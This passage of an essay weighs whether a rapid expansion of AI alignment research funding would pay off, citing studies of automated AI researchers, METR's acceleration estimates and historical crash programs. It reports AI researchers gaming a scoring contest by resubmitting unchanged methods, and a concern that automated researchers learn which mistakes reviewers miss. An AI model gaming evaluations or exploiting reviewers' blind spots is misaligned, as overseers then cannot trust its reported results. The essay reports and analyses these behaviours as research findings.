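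Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The human ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five AI researchers for that long costs about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their results. The AI researchers' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some evidence against the worry about extrapolation.

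The contest was not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. The AIs also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score. Still, this research resembles work on the steam engine much more than a cancer trial, because trials are cheap enough and results clear enough for researchers to make progress without a theory.

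### Does automation make rapid growth cheaper?

Adding AIs as researchers takes money and computing power but not years of training, so it should lower adjustment costs. A funder can also switch them off when the budget stops growing, without ending anyone's career. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI already do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labor.

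The evaluation group METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes that extra AI labor has sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power, though he thinks one could still come. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

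AI systems still do much worse when the work requires judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent for a coin toss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing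 time.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work is judgment. If people must do a share j of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

If AI makes everything except human judgment ten times faster, research speeds up 5.3 times when judgment is 10 percent of the work, but only 2.7 times when it is 30 percent. Leike says that judgment takes up a very small part of his researchers' time today, and he would let models try many ideas and filter the results. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could filter them reliably. They expect automated researchers to learn which mistakes reviewers miss, and to repeat each other's errors because they share the same training. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, later helped found Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation but is not confident that it will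 work in time.

Automation makes it easier to expand research, but it helps much more with running experiments than with judging their results. A funder could now very quickly expand research on failures that can be measured. Research on other failures still depends on experienced researchers, who are scarce and now have more results to check. Automation also speeds up AI companies' work on more capable systems, which leaves less time to solve alignment.

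### Is a wasteful field better than a tiny one?

In 2023 there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, one for every 300 or so people in machine learning, according to the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. *How hard a problem is alignment?* roughly estimates that Apollo and the rocketry before it took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years, which is more than 10,000 years of work for a field of 300. Nobody knows whether alignment needs anywhere near as much.

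Supporters of rapid growth argue that a large, wasteful field still discovers more than a small, efficient one. Cancer research has wasted a lot of money, but 300 perfectly coordinated scientists would surely have achieved less. Supporters also point out that machine learning is huge, receives plenty of public money and makes steady progress.

Opponents reply that in a field with poor feedback, bad research can crowd out good. Money attracts people who relabel what they already do as alignment. They soon outnumber the others, review each other's proposals and train the newcomers. Suppose a field grows from 300 researchers, half of them good judges of the problem, to 3,000, a tenth of them good judges. The number of good judges doubles, but if the funder picks review panels of five at random, the chance that good judges form a majority falls from 50 percent to less than 1 percent. The virus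 program had a similar problem, because its panels were full of people who depended on its contracts.

Cancer research could survive a lot of bad work because drug trials eventually showed which treatments helped. Machine learning also has quick tests, so the opponents' argument is weak for measurable failures like those Chen and colleagues studied. It is much stronger for systems that people can't check. The argument also depends on the funder being unable to recognize good judges. A funder could choose its panels carefully, though in the United States scientists may not make the funding decisions at all. According to Kovac, a proposed rule would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which research proposals receive federal money.

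Private money is not automatically safer than public money, though some opponents of public funding trust private donors more because those donors understood the problem early. A few people at one charity can now commit $160 million in six weeks without approval from an outside panel, which might notice if they had misjudged the field.

### What a handful of cases can show

Historians have only a few funding surges of this size to learn from. Most were American, and they were not independent. Livermore built the mirror machine and NIF and also worked on SDI's X-ray laser, so some of the apparent pattern may come from how one laboratory worked.

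People also remember these programs partly because they went wrong, so it is easy to mistake a feature they share for a cause of their failure. Politicians set an ambitious date for conquering cancer, but President Kennedy also set one for reaching the Moon, and NASA met it. The Manhattan Project built huge factories before it had a working bomb. A fair test would need a list of all crash programs, including the forgotten ones, and would compare how often each feature appeared among the successes and the failures. Martin and Halina warn that comparisons with the Manhattan Project rely on its reputation for success, and comparisons with the War on Cancer can be just as unfair because of its reputation for failure.

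No one knows what would have happened without the funding surges. Cancer death rates fell in other countries too, and nobody built the fusion machines that Congress declined to fund. The best estimates of what extra money achieves come from NIH applications near the funding line, but these estimates cover only small changes in an established system.

Alignment funders could collect similar evidence as they go. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 teams that narrowly missed. Following both groups for several years would show whether the grants affected what researchers worked on and whether they stayed in the field. With so few teams, only a large effect would be detectable, and someone would still have to judge the quality of the research.
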